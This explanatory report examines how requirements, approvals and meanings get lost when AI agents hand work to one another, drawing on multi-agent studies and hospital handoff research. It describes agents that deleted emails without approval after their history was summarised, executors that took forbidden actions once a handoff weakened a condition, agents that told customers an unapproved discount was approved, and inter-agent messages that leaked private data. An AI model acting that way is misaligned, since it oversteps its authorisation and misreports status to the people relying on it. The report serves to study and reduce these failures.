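In a controlled test, the researchers reintroduced this fault into a repaired version of the agent. With the fault, the agent still found the cause in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without it, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68. The agent could find the cause by other routes. In a harder case with fewer clues, it succeeded in three of six runs without the fault and none of five with it. These samples are too small to establish how much the fault reduces accuracy.

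Information also disappeared when the agent divided its investigation among several workers. In another set of runs, 98 of 554 workers passed on nothing, and the final report read as if they had looked and found nothing. The same mistake could happen with the laptop order. If the request doesn't mention docking stations, the procurement agent can't tell whether the assistant checked them or never thought of them, and it will probably assume that there is no problem.

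### Should the sender pass on everything?

The obvious remedy is to send the full record, which has drawbacks, but the evidence so far mostly favours it. Liu's agents lost nothing with the full record, and it gave the best results for all six receivers in HSC-Bench and for the successors that KC and Budathoki tested.

A longer handoff can reduce the total amount of text a successor reads, as long as the successor would otherwise have to rediscover what was left out. In *Handoff Debt*, the successor's first prompt had a median of 87,000 characters with the full record and about 10,000 with notes. The successors then needed fewer steps than those that had only the files, and so read about half as much text in total.

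A long record can also mislead the receiver. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested switching between a weaker and a stronger model in the middle of programming tasks. The receiver always had the original task and the edited files, but only sometimes the other model's record. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Handoff | Record passed on | Claude models | GPT models |
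|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger | Full | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Weaker to stronger | None | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger to weaker | Full | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger to weaker | None | 60.9% | 75.4% |

The stronger model did worse when given the weaker model's record, probably because it followed the earlier wrong turns, while the weaker model did better with the stronger model's record. Telling the stronger Claude model that another model had done the earlier work improved its result by only about one point. Each pair came from a single vendor, so the results may differ across vendors. Still, they suggest that a capable procurement agent would do better with the employee's original request than with a confused assistant's reasoning about it.

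Models also tend to make more mistakes as the text in front of them grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare this effect with the loss from summarising. In their illustrative example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time, keeping all its earlier work in front of it. Its chance of an error therefore grows from about 1 per cent on the first transaction to 5 per cent on the 22nd and 19 per cent on the 100th. A fresh agent starts again at about 1 per cent, but each handoff adds a 2 per cent risk. With these numbers, a relay that changes agents after every transaction does better than a single agent only when the ledger has 22 or more transactions.

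Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for one model on a real version of the task and predicted that agents working five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at a depth of 10 steps. They did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but nobody tested whether a single agent does better on shorter tasks. A request for 40 laptops is short, so concern about attention is a poor reason to leave out details, at least in the first handoff.

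Messages between agents can breach confidentiality even when the final answer doesn't. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested systems in which a coordinating agent delegates work to others. Messages between the agents exposed private data that the task didn't require in 68.8 per cent of runs, compared with 27.2 per cent for the final answers. The models date from 2024 and some scenarios included attackers, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems in ordinary use. The gap between the two rates matters more, because a company that checks only final answers will miss most of the exposure.

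Summarising in prose doesn't reliably remove private information. As *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) explains, an agent that delegates a task restates it in its own words, so a private value may turn up as a paraphrase. Software can find and block the number 60,000 in a budget field much more easily than a sentence about having "a little under sixty to spend". Reid and colleagues likewise consider free text riskier than fixed fields, but note that fixed fields limit such leaks without preventing them all.

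The employer can give its own procurement agent a short structured note along with the employee's original messages, or at least a way to search them. The supplier's sales agent should see neither the budget nor the conversation. Liu's results suggest that the procurement agent should write its order to the sales agent from the employee's messages, not from the assistant's summary, so that the requirements are compressed once instead of twice.

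## How a requirement loses its force between agents

In the laptop order, the assistant ends its request with "security approval pending". The procurement agent writes "approval pending, should follow shortly" in its notes, tells the sales agent that "internal sign-off is being finalised", and then places the order. A search for the missing approval would find it mentioned in all three messages, but none of these mentions prevents the order.

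The approval is a binding condition, a requirement that forbids an action until a specified event has happened. A handoff can mention such a condition but lose its force, so the receiving agent knows about the approval but may go ahead with the order without it.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines this force by four properties. The condition is available when an agent is about to act, it is attached to the agent's authority to act, software or a person can check the action against it, and someone can later reconstruct why the action went ahead. The approval condition on the laptop order has the first property, since the procurement agent can read the remark. It lacks the second, because the agent's permission to buy doesn't depend on the approval.

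### When the mention disappears too

A condition can also lose its force when a summary omits it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. At first, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After software replaced its history with a summary and the user asked it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

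When the user restated the instruction in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent may be less likely to follow a repeated instruction after a summary like that.

Conditions seem especially likely to disappear from summaries. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents and found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Neither study tested a handoff, since in both an agent continued from a summary of its own session, but "don't order before security approves" is the kind of instruction that the summaries dropped most often.

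### A reviewer, a handoff writer and an executor

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one agent has correctly found a binding condition and another has to act on it. Their invented office tasks include sharing documents, exporting customer data and changing audit logs. In each task, a reviewer with all the information identifies an unmet condition, a second model call writes the handoff, and a third, the executor, chooses an action from a fixed list. The executor sees the handoff and the goal but not the full policy or the true state of the approval.

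In one task, somebody wants to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the security review is missing. The reviewer notices, but the handoff then describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the summary. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

The main experiment had 1,296 such episodes across six model configurations, and the reviewer had found the problem in all of them. Any failure therefore arose later. Sun and colleagues describe a condition by four fields, given here for the laptop order:

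- stop status: do not order
- prerequisite: security approval of this model
- authority: the security department
- fallback: request the approval and reserve stock without committing

The study compared handoffs that carried the condition over unchanged with five ways of rewriting it. A condition counted as disabled if the handoff left it out, turned it into a caveat, postponed it or lost fields the executor needed. For each type of rewriting, the table shows the version that disabled the most conditions.

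| Way of rewriting | How it might read in the laptop order | Conditions disabled | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Do not order until security approves the model" | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated compression | "40 laptops, Friday, approval pending" | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Deferring ownership | "Whoever places the order can check on the approval" | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated agreement that the risk is low | "Everyone considers this a routine purchase" | 76.4% | 33.3% |
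| Fitting the condition into a plan | "Order today, with approval to follow" | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Citing a precedent | "Security approved a similar model last year" | 38.3% | 24.2% |

A program decided whether a condition was disabled, partly from the handoff writer's answers about it, and such answers are weak evidence. Five other language models judged 240 handoffs without knowing how they were produced. Their majority agreed with the program in 93 per cent of the clear cases, so the overall result doesn't seem to depend on the program. On whether a handoff still named the responsible authority, they agreed with it in only 65 per cent of cases.

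### Why the worst handoffs didn't cause the most forbidden actions

Repeated compression disabled more conditions than deferring ownership did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. If forbidden actions occurred only after a condition was disabled, about 79 per cent of the conditions disabled by deferral led to a forbidden action, compared with 33 per cent of those disabled by compression.

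Sun and colleagues explain that the action depends on how the executor treats a handoff as well as on what the handoff contains. The kind of damage to the handoff probably matters too. An executor can mistake a deferred condition for permission. In one of the paper's examples, an old note is treated as authorisation and no specific agent is responsible for checking it. Compression, by contrast, mostly removes information. It removed or weakened the stop status in 86 per cent of the compressed handoffs but the fallback in only 54 per cent, so many executors could still see a safe alternative.

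However, compression does not consistently lead to fewer forbidden actions than deferral. In a separate set of compression tests, the two most heavily compressed kinds of handoff disabled every condition and led to forbidden actions in 83 and 79 per cent of episodes. Their wording also suggested that the team had agreed to deliver, which may have pushed the executor towards acting. When the researchers rebuilt the experiment in two common agent frameworks, compression led to as many forbidden actions as deferral in AutoGen and more in LangGraph, though with only eight episodes per combination. There is better support for the finding that one can't predict forbidden actions from the number of damaged handoffs.

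### Repairing the handoff or checking the action

Sun and colleagues then gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, to two executors. In some runs they repaired the handoff, and in others they left it alone and changed the executor's instructions or the information it had.

| Change | Handoffs with the condition intact | Executor recognised the condition | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
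| None | 4.7% | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Restore all four fields | 100% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Restore all except the stop status | 0% | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Tell the executor to check for visible authorisation | 4.7% | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Give the executor the result of a permission lookup | 4.7% | 82.8% | 0% |

Both approaches nearly eliminated forbidden actions, but only the first corrected the handoff. The authorisation check leaves the misleading text in place, so the next agent to read the handoff would still see it.

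A related test shows most clearly the difference between mentioning a requirement and giving it force. Without any repair, newly written handoffs led to forbidden actions in 81.2 per cent of cases. The researchers added one field at a time to these handoffs. Adding the prerequisite, which says what is missing, left the rate at 73.4 per cent, while adding the stop status reduced it to zero. For the laptop order, this suggests that "security approval is missing" does little by itself to prevent the purchase, and that "do not order" is far more effective.

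These results partly reflect the executor's instructions, which were to treat the handoff as authoritative and choose a safe alternative if it stated an explicit stop. If the handoff contained only a caveat, the executor could continue. The near-zero rate with the stop status therefore shows that the executors followed their instructions, but not that every vendor's agent would stop. An agent instructed to question what it receives would probably have a rate below 85.2 per cent, as the effect of the authorisation check suggests.

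### What a test of the final outcome misses

A test that counts only forbidden actions can give a perfect score to a chain that damages its records. After a light summary, a quarter of the conditions were disabled, but no executor took a forbidden action. GPT-5.4 mini also took none in the main experiment, although 22.7 per cent of its episodes had a disabled condition. DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode had a disabled condition in 64.8 per cent of its episodes and took a forbidden action in 58.3 per cent.

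A careless message from the assistant does little harm if the procurement agent always checks the security department's records before it orders. That is a good reason to have the check, and an employer who cares only about preventing orders for unapproved laptops may see no need to test the quality of the notes. But this protection depends on the agent doing the checking staying the same. Vendor B may replace the model inside its procurement agent, or the employer may give the same notes to another agent that has no such check. A test that inspects the handoffs as well as the orders would reveal the weakness before either change.

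The study is strong evidence that a rewritten condition can stop working while it is still visible, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Its percentages are not failure rates for handoffs in ordinary use, because the tasks were synthetic, the permissions never changed and the executor had only a few actions to choose from. Each rewriting also came from a setting designed to produce it, such as a plan or a deadline placed ahead of the condition. In the repeated compression, one model wrote all the simulated stages in a single response, without separate agents passing the work along.

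### What counts as an interaction failure

In EAIR, the framework that includes false corroboration among its thirteen risks, the agents write the handoffs themselves as they work. Ma and colleagues build small simulated companies with roles, policies, permissions and a complete record of events. For each risk, they specify an operation and a property that it must preserve. In one simulation, several service agents pay compensation to the same customer, and the total must stay within 40 dollars a quarter. Each agent may approve up to 20 dollars on its own. In one run, the total had already reached 40 dollars when two more agents paid 10 and 15 dollars. Every payment was within the individual limit, but the customer received 65 dollars.

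To call something an interaction failure, Ma and colleagues require four things:

1. They can identify the boundary where agents or stages of the work meet, such as a handoff or a review.
2. What happened at that boundary introduced the violation, made it worse, authorised it or let it through despite a check that belonged there.
3. The required property no longer holds at the point that matters.
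4. Specific steps in the record connect the boundary to the violation.

The second requirement excludes errors that later agents merely copy. If the assistant gets the model number wrong and the other agents repeat it, the mistake is still one agent's error. It becomes an interaction failure if, for example, a later form lists the number as verified. The missing approval qualifies more easily, because a remark about an unmet condition became an order at the handoff. The third requirement excludes errors that somebody catches in time, which Ma and colleagues count separately as intercepted.

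### A discount that nobody approved

In the handoff experiment, a customer wants an 18 per cent discount on a renewal. A finance manager says in a meeting that he is personally inclined to support it, but only a pricing committee can approve it, and the committee doesn't know about the request. Agents in six roles handle the case over two rounds. The first agent reads the meeting transcript and writes a summary. Others update the customer database, prepare a forecast and draft an email, and a sales agent decides whether to send it. A finance-review agent deals with requests for approval. All the agents except the first work from what earlier agents wrote.

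In one recorded run, agents went from omitting a manager's hedge to describing a discount as approved over five messages, although the approval was missing. The first message, a summary, left out the hedge. The database entry that followed showed the request as reviewed, although nobody had submitted it. The third and fourth messages still said that approval was necessary. In the fifth, an agent combined the different versions into an email that presented the discount as approved, even though it had earlier recognised that the approval was missing.

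Ma and colleagues ran 150 episodes with ten models under five conditions. The status of the discount drifted somewhere in 96 of them, and a later step intercepted 60 of those (62.5 per cent) before they reached the customer. The sales agent's decision about sending the email accounted for 35 of these interceptions. In 38 episodes, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. That is two more than the 36 drifts that no later step intercepted, so in a few cases the error presumably first appeared in the email.

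The agents preserved the basic facts much better than their status. The manager's hedge was missing from 93.8 per cent of the first summaries, while at most 3.3 per cent of the messages at any stage got the scope of the discount wrong. The database contributed because its status field had only four possible values, and none meant "one manager likes the idea but the committee hasn't seen it". When the database and the summary disagreed, the agent combining them chose the version closer to a commitment in 41 of 50 cases, and it never pointed out the contradiction in any of the 50.

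### Do the two studies support each other?

Both studies found that agents can keep the subject of a message but change what the next agent may do about it, and that a late check can hide earlier damage. Each study makes up for a weakness in the other. Sun and colleagues designed the rewritings they used, while the agents in EAIR changed the discount's status without being told to, though under a deadline and with a poor database form. EAIR can show where a status changed, but it is harder to tell which words caused the next agent to act. Sun and colleagues' repaired handoffs provide that evidence, since only the handoff differed between runs.

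The changes run in opposite directions. In EAIR, a tentative opinion became a firm approval, while in the other study a firm requirement became a loose suggestion. Both changes removed an obstacle to finishing the task, which may be why they occurred, but neither study tested this.

A simpler tendency, to make claims sound more certain when rewording them, could account for much of the EAIR result. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword single sentences from science and medicine. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it in 20 per cent of the medical sentences after one rewording and in 40 per cent after five. These models had no deal to close, so a hedge can disappear without that pressure. However, this tendency doesn't explain why a requirement weakens, because "approval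 is a formality" expresses no more doubt than "approval is required" but imposes less of an obligation.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether extra fields help. Restoring four fields eliminated forbidden actions in one study. In EAIR, the database version with four extra approval fields produced the most false emails, 12 in 30 episodes against 9 in the ordinary version. That difference could be chance, but agents also contacted the approver least often in this version. Ma and colleagues suggest that a completed approval field may look like evidence that somebody has done the review.

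The results probably conflict because the fields' contents came from different sources. Sun and colleagues filled their fields from the correct source record, whereas the agents in EAIR filled in the database themselves. More careful instructions may not be enough either. After Ma and colleagues strengthened the sales agent's check before sending, 3 of 20 new emails still misstated the decision. In some of these, an outdated summary had overwritten a genuine approval. If the assistant in the laptop order fills in an approval field from its own understanding, the procurement agent gets the same unreliable remark in a more official form. The field is much more useful if its value comes from the security department's current record.

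## The same term with different meanings on each side

Reid and colleagues use the term "semantic divergence" for cases where agents from different organisations share field names, status labels, units or deadlines but interpret them differently. A sender can then fill in a field correctly, from the right source, and still mislead the receiver.

The model number in the laptop order is wrong by anybody's records, and the warning about the docking stations is missing from the message. With semantic divergence, each agent is right by its own definitions and the message contains everything its format requires, but the combined result is wrong. This is partly an omission, since the definition is missing, and sending it is one of the remedies. But someone who rereads the message for gaps won't find any, because both sides think they know what the words mean.

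### Friday and 60,000 euros

Suppose the carrier collects the 40 laptops on Friday afternoon and needs two working days to get them to the office. The supplier's system records the order as delivered on Friday, but the laptops arrive on Tuesday. Both meanings of "delivered" appear in the Incoterms, the International Chamber of Commerce's standard terms for trade contracts. A seller on "FCA" terms delivers by handing the goods to the carrier, while on "DAP" terms delivery happens at the agreed destination. If the carrier had collected the laptops on Wednesday, they would have arrived on Friday and nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

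The budget has the same problem. The employer's limit of 60,000 euros includes tax, but the procurement agent compares it with a quote that doesn't. The table assumes a tax rate of 20 per cent.

| Price per laptop | Quote without tax | Amount payable | Agent's check of the quote | Employer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 euros | 48,000 euros | 57,600 euros | Passes | Kept |
| 1,400 euros | 56,000 euros | 67,200 euros | Passes | Exceeded by 7,200 euros |
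| 1,550 euros | 62,000 euros | 74,400 euros | Fails | Order stopped in time |

At a tax rate of t, an order breaks the limit unnoticed if the quote is at least 60,000 / (1 + t) euros but below 60,000. At 20 per cent, this range runs from 50,000 euros to just under 60,000. A company could place dozens of orders outside it without trouble, so a record of successful orders is weak evidence that two agents mean the same thing by a term.

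### What a shared form can and can't catch

Reid and colleagues illustrate the value of structured handoffs with the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The request is accurate, but it doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. In a second version of the example, the chatbot fills in a form. The fields for airport and class are empty, so the booking agent stops and has the chatbot ask the contractor for the missing details.

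The form helps here because an empty field is easy to detect and the chatbot left the fields empty instead of guessing. Now suppose the form has a budget field, which the company uses for the flight alone and the booking agent's vendor uses for the whole trip. The chatbot enters 800 dollars. The field is filled in and the number is plausible, so the booking agent has no reason to stop, and it looks for a flight and two hotel nights for that amount.

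Reid and colleagues acknowledge that even agreed schemas between organisations have this limit.

### Health records: the same code, different numbers

Hospitals have exchanged data between different vendors' systems for much longer than companies have connected agents. *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians* (Everson, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels of interoperability defined by the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society.

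| Level | What the two sides share | In the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | A connection | The agents can exchange messages |
| Structural | A format | Both can find the delivery date |
| Semantic | Definitions | Both take it to mean arrival at the office |
| Organisational | Rules and governance | The companies have agreed who settles a dispute about it |

Problems of meaning appear only once the lower levels work, and in US medicine they often don't. Everson and colleagues asked family doctors about medication records and found that 32 per cent often received outside records automatically. 
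Some 21 per cent also found the information easily, and 13 per cent could do all of this and easily reconcile it with their own records.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used standard from the organisation HL7, supplies the structure. It defines record types called resources, such as one for laboratory results with fields including the test, the value and the unit. A profile adapts a resource to a particular use, for instance by making an optional field compulsory or naming the vocabulary its codes must come from. The meaning comes largely from those vocabularies. The health app in *HL7 FHIR with SNOMED-CT to Achieve Semantic and Structural Interoperability* uses FHIR profiles for structure and codes from SNOMED CT, a dictionary of clinical terms, for meaning. The main vocabulary for laboratory tests is LOINC. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names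 and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* states that each LOINC code combines six attributes, including the substance tested and the type of sample. Glucose in blood and glucose in urine therefore have different codes.

Even with such codes, a result can arrive intact but mean something different to the reader. In *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024) created the same fictional patient at hospitals in Omaha and Dallas and exchanged results for nine laboratory tests between them. The values were averages that laboratories using each hospital's equipment had reported for samples of a single specimen, so ideally the two hospitals' values would match.

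| Test | Omaha | Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| D-dimer (blood clotting) | 278.7 ng/mL, normal below 500 | 0.368 mcg/mL, normal up to 0.50 |
| Troponin I (heart damage) | 14 pg/mL, normal below 21 | 44.1 pg/mL, normal up to 45 |
| Haemoglobin A1c (long-term blood sugar) | 5.92%, normal from 4.0 to 6.0 | 5.74%, normal below 5.7 |

D-dimer is the clearest case of one term having different meanings, because both hospitals used the same, correct LOINC code. Converting the units turns Dallas's 0.368 into 368, which is still 32 per cent higher than Omaha's figure because the instruments differ. The troponin values have the same unit, but a normal result from Dallas is more than twice Omaha's upper limit. Luu and colleagues warn that a doctor who applied the local range could wrongly diagnose a heart problem. Omaha classes the higher haemoglobin A1c value as normal, while Dallas classes the lower one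 as slightly too high.

The units and normal ranges did reach the other hospital, but Luu and colleagues point out that one common view of the record hides them until the doctor hovers over the result. Sending a definition therefore doesn't guarantee that the person making the decision will see it. They also found that the hospitals used different codes for three of the six tests compared in detail, in one case because Dallas had wrongly chosen the code for an older kind of troponin test.

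One invented patient can't show how often such problems occur. Both hospitals also used software from the same vendor, and Luu and colleagues expect exchanges between vendors to be worse. Bernstam, Warner and colleagues (2022) provide some support for this in *Quantitating and assessing interoperability between electronic health records*. Across 68 cancer-care sites, average interoperability was 0.68 between sites with the same vendor and 0.22 between sites with different ones. But the study counted data as understood only if the receiving site used exactly the same text for the item, as Jercich explains in *Even using the same EHR vendor doesn't guarantee interoperability*. A language model would often recognise two spellings of one drug, so the gap probably overstates the difficulty for agents. The measure can also understate the difficulty, since the two D-dimer results had identical codes.

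### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The best-known engineering example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in September 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put the cost at $125 million and described two teams that used different systems of measurement. The teams had agreed on a unit in writing and one side didn't use it, so this isn't purely a case of one term with two meanings. But the wrong numbers looked valid to the people who received them, as they would have if there had been no agreement.

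According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels and regularly fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. Ground software calculated the impulse, which is force multiplied by time, and navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it to estimate the trajectory. The ground software gave the impulse in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software read it as newton-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a value of 10 in the file meant the thrusters had delivered about 44.5 newton-seconds, while the navigators counted 10.

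Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the errors built up on the way to Mars. The spacecraft was supposed to pass 226 kilometres above the planet at its first closest approach. It passed at about 57 kilometres, below the 80 that NASA considered the minimum for survival.

Several checks could have caught the problem:

- The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software's developers didn't follow it, and apparently nobody tested the ground software from end to end.
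- The navigators noticed within a week of first using the files, in April 1999, that something was wrong with the data. They tried to resolve it by email instead of through the formal system for reporting anomalies.
- The spacecraft made the same calculation in the correct unit and sent its results to Earth. The navigators didn't know this until long after launch, so they made no early comparison.
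- In the final week, the estimated altitude fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival to 110. The team discussed an emergency correction but had not prepared one.

The error was also hard to detect because the navigators could measure motion only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line.

The files also had formatting errors, which kept the navigators from using them for the first four months. Formatting errors are hard to overlook because the software can't use a file that has them. Once somebody had fixed the formatting, the navigators began to rely on numbers in the wrong unit.

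### Agreeing on terms, sending definitions and confirming them

Reid and colleagues recommend that companies define terms such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment" in the agreement between them. They also suggest a clause on whose reading prevails in a dispute, since otherwise each side can claim that its agent acted correctly. This is probably worth the effort for a regular supplier, but less so for a single order.

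The orbiter shows that a written definition is not enough if nobody tests whether the software follows it. One trial order with a known price and tax rate would reveal the budget problem, because the two agents would report different totals. Agents can also end up with different definitions later. *The Semantic Training Gap* describes a system of industrial agents in which nothing ensured that they used the same version of the definitions. An agent there could also call one workstation "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area", although only one of these names matched the definitions. A fixed list of permitted values would prevent the naming problem, but it would not stop two agents from using "delivered" with different meanings.

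People also choose the wrong code from a shared vocabulary. *Encoding laboratory testing data* found that medical centres' LOINC codes differed from the test manufacturer's for 136 of 331 tests (41 per cent). McDonald, Baik and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-mappings between a producer’s quantitative test codes and LOINC codes*, found wrong codes on only 4.6 per cent of nearly 180 million results. The first figure counts each test once, while the second counts results and so gives more weight to common tests, which had lower error rates. Also, a code that differs from the manufacturer's isn't always wrong.

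McDonald and colleagues also provide the best evidence for sending units and other details with a value. Their software looked for contradictions between a code and the rest of the record, such as a result in grams per litre under a code for a concentration in moles. Automatic detection and correction reduced the error rate from 4.6 to 0.1 per cent. The same principle could apply to the laptop order. If the quote gave the price without tax, the tax and the total in separate fields, software could check the sum and compare the right figure with the limit. This works less well for D-dimer, because results from different instruments still differ after conversion.

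Read-back, the receiver's restatement of the request, can catch a difference in meaning that the form's designers didn't anticipate, but only if it is worded differently from the request. If the sales agent replies "Confirmed, delivered by Friday", neither side will notice the mismatch, and the laptops will still arrive on Tuesday. A reply of "The carrier collects on Friday, the laptops reach your office on Tuesday, and you pay 67,200 euros" would reveal both problems before the order is binding.

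### Do language models ask what a term means?

An agent built on a language model can ask what "delivered" means, while older software could do so only if a programmer had foreseen the question. The available evidence suggests that models seldom ask unprompted. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 per cent. When the models were given only the questions, nearly all their replies contained an answer, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

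Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they may have recognised less ambiguity than these percentages suggest. The models were old by 2026, none newer than GPT-4.1, and answering a factual question is different from placing an order.

Newer agents make similar mistakes in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines whether agents know when not to act. In five cases where the instruction contained an ambiguous verb, no model told the user about the ambiguity. Some chose the less risky meaning, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". These cases come from an analysis of failures, so they don't show how often agents fail to ask.

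Asking also helps only if the question is specific. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, describes three ways they mishandle ambiguous terms. Some silently assume a meaning, such as taking "clean up" the data to mean deleting incomplete rows. Some ask a question that is too general, such as "Can you provide more details?" Others invent a condition and continue. In the laptop order, a general question would probably get the reply that everything is in the request. Inventing a condition is slightly better than silently assuming a meaning if the agent states the condition, because the employer can correct a statement such as "I will assume the limit excludes tax."

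Semantic divergence is probably harder for an agent to notice than the ambiguities in these tests. If the sales agent's instructions define "delivered" precisely, the word won't look ambiguous to the agent. Su and Cardie found that models asked even fewer questions when they also received relevant background text. An employer can avoid relying on the agent to notice the ambiguity by having the procurement agent's software block every order until the supplier has stated the arrival date at the office and the total including tax.

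## What research on hospital handoffs shows

Some hospitals use a standard format when one doctor passes patients to the next. The receiving doctor also repeats the information so that the first can correct any mistake, as a pilot does with an air traffic controller's instructions. Hospitals offer the best evidence on whether these routines reduce errors, because doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, mistakes can do serious harm, and researchers can count them using medical records. Limits on trainee doctors' working hours have also made handoffs more frequent, and the body that accredits American training programmes requires them to teach trainees how to do them.

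A medical handoff, like the one in the laptop order, transfers responsibility as well as information, so the receiver has to deal with whatever the sender leaves out. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, show how much information is lost without a routine. Thirty doctors in Geneva, almost none of them trained in handoffs, took over some simulated patients, worked for a while and then each handed six patients to a colleague. On average they passed on about 52 per cent of the items that three senior doctors considered essential, while about 63 per cent of what they passed on wasn't on the seniors' list. Experienced doctors did no better than trainees. Other experts might have drawn up a different list, so these figures are rough. A clearer result comes from the start of the exercise, when the same doctors received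 handoffs. All of them asked questions, but only one summarised what the sender had said, and only for a single patient.

### SBAR and I-PASS

One common format is SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* (Heilman, Flanigan and colleagues, 2016) describes an emergency department where doctors already organised their spoken handoffs this way. In the laptop order, the assistant would write that an employee needs 40 laptops by Friday (situation), that one model doesn't work with the docking stations (background), that nobody may order before security approves (assessment) and that the procurement agent should request the approval now (recommendation). SBAR puts a message in a sensible order, but none of its four parts requires an answer from the receiver.

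A group of American and Canadian paediatricians developed I-PASS, which does require one. Its name is a mnemonic for five parts, which Soares, Rodrigues and Carmona (2023) define in *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)*.

| Part | In a hospital | In the laptop order | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", who may get worse | "Blocked: do not order yet" | The receiver overlooks the most urgent point |
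| Patient summary | What brought the patient in, what has happened since and the plan | 40 laptops, the budget with tax, the problem with the docking stations | The receiver lacks the context |
| Action list | What remains to be done, by when and by whom | "Procurement agent: request security approval today" | Nobody takes on an unfinished task |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and what to do then | "If there is no approval by Wednesday, reserve stock and tell the employee" | The receiver has to improvise when a foreseeable problem occurs |
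| Synthesis by the receiver | The receiver summarises, asks questions and restates the main tasks | The procurement agent restates the order in its own words | The sender wrongly believes that the receiver has understood |

I-PASS would help with most of the faults in the laptop order, but not with the wrong model number. The assistant would put that number in the summary, the procurement agent would repeat it accurately, and the assistant would confirm it. Read-back can show that a message arrived intact, but it can reveal an error in the original message only if the person confirming it knows better than the sender, as the employee would here.

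### Senders overestimate what they have communicated

The receiver's synthesis addresses a problem that the sender can't easily notice. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed interns (doctors in their first year of training) at the University of Chicago about 72 patients. They asked each outgoing intern to predict what the incoming intern would name as the important information about each patient, then asked the incoming intern what it was.

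In 60 per cent of cases, the intern handing off failed to convey the most important piece of information but believed they had conveyed it. The sending and receiving interns also gave different reasons for 60 per cent of the items. They could look at the written handoff during the interviews, so poor memory doesn't fully explain the results. Both still rated the quality of the handoffs highly, which suggests that senders' and receivers' own ratings are a poor way to evaluate handoffs.

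The measure is rather strict, because an incoming intern who knew a fact but didn't consider it important would presumably count as having missed it. This strictness is partly justified, since a receiver who doesn't realise a fact is important may not act on it.

Receivers correctly picked up 65 per cent of tasks and 69 per cent of warnings about what to expect, but only 38 per cent of plain facts. If the pattern holds outside hospitals, wording an item as a task ("check that the model fits the docking stations") is safer than stating it as a plain fact ("one laptop doesn't fit the docking stations"). However, Chang and colleagues didn't test the same item in different wordings, so the interns may simply have paid more attention to more important items.

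Chang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to egocentric thinking, in which speakers judge a message by what they already know. A brief hint seems perfectly clear to someone who has treated a patient all day. Keysar, a co-author, said in UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital*, "It's very difficult for us to gauge how well we are understood."

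### Fewer errors in nine hospitals

The best-known evidence that a better handoff routine protects patients comes from Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. They introduced the I-PASS handoff programme for trainee doctors on children's wards in nine American and Canadian hospitals. At each hospital, they counted errors for six months, spent the next six months introducing the programme, and then counted errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first count. The two counts covered 10,740 admissions across the nine hospitals.

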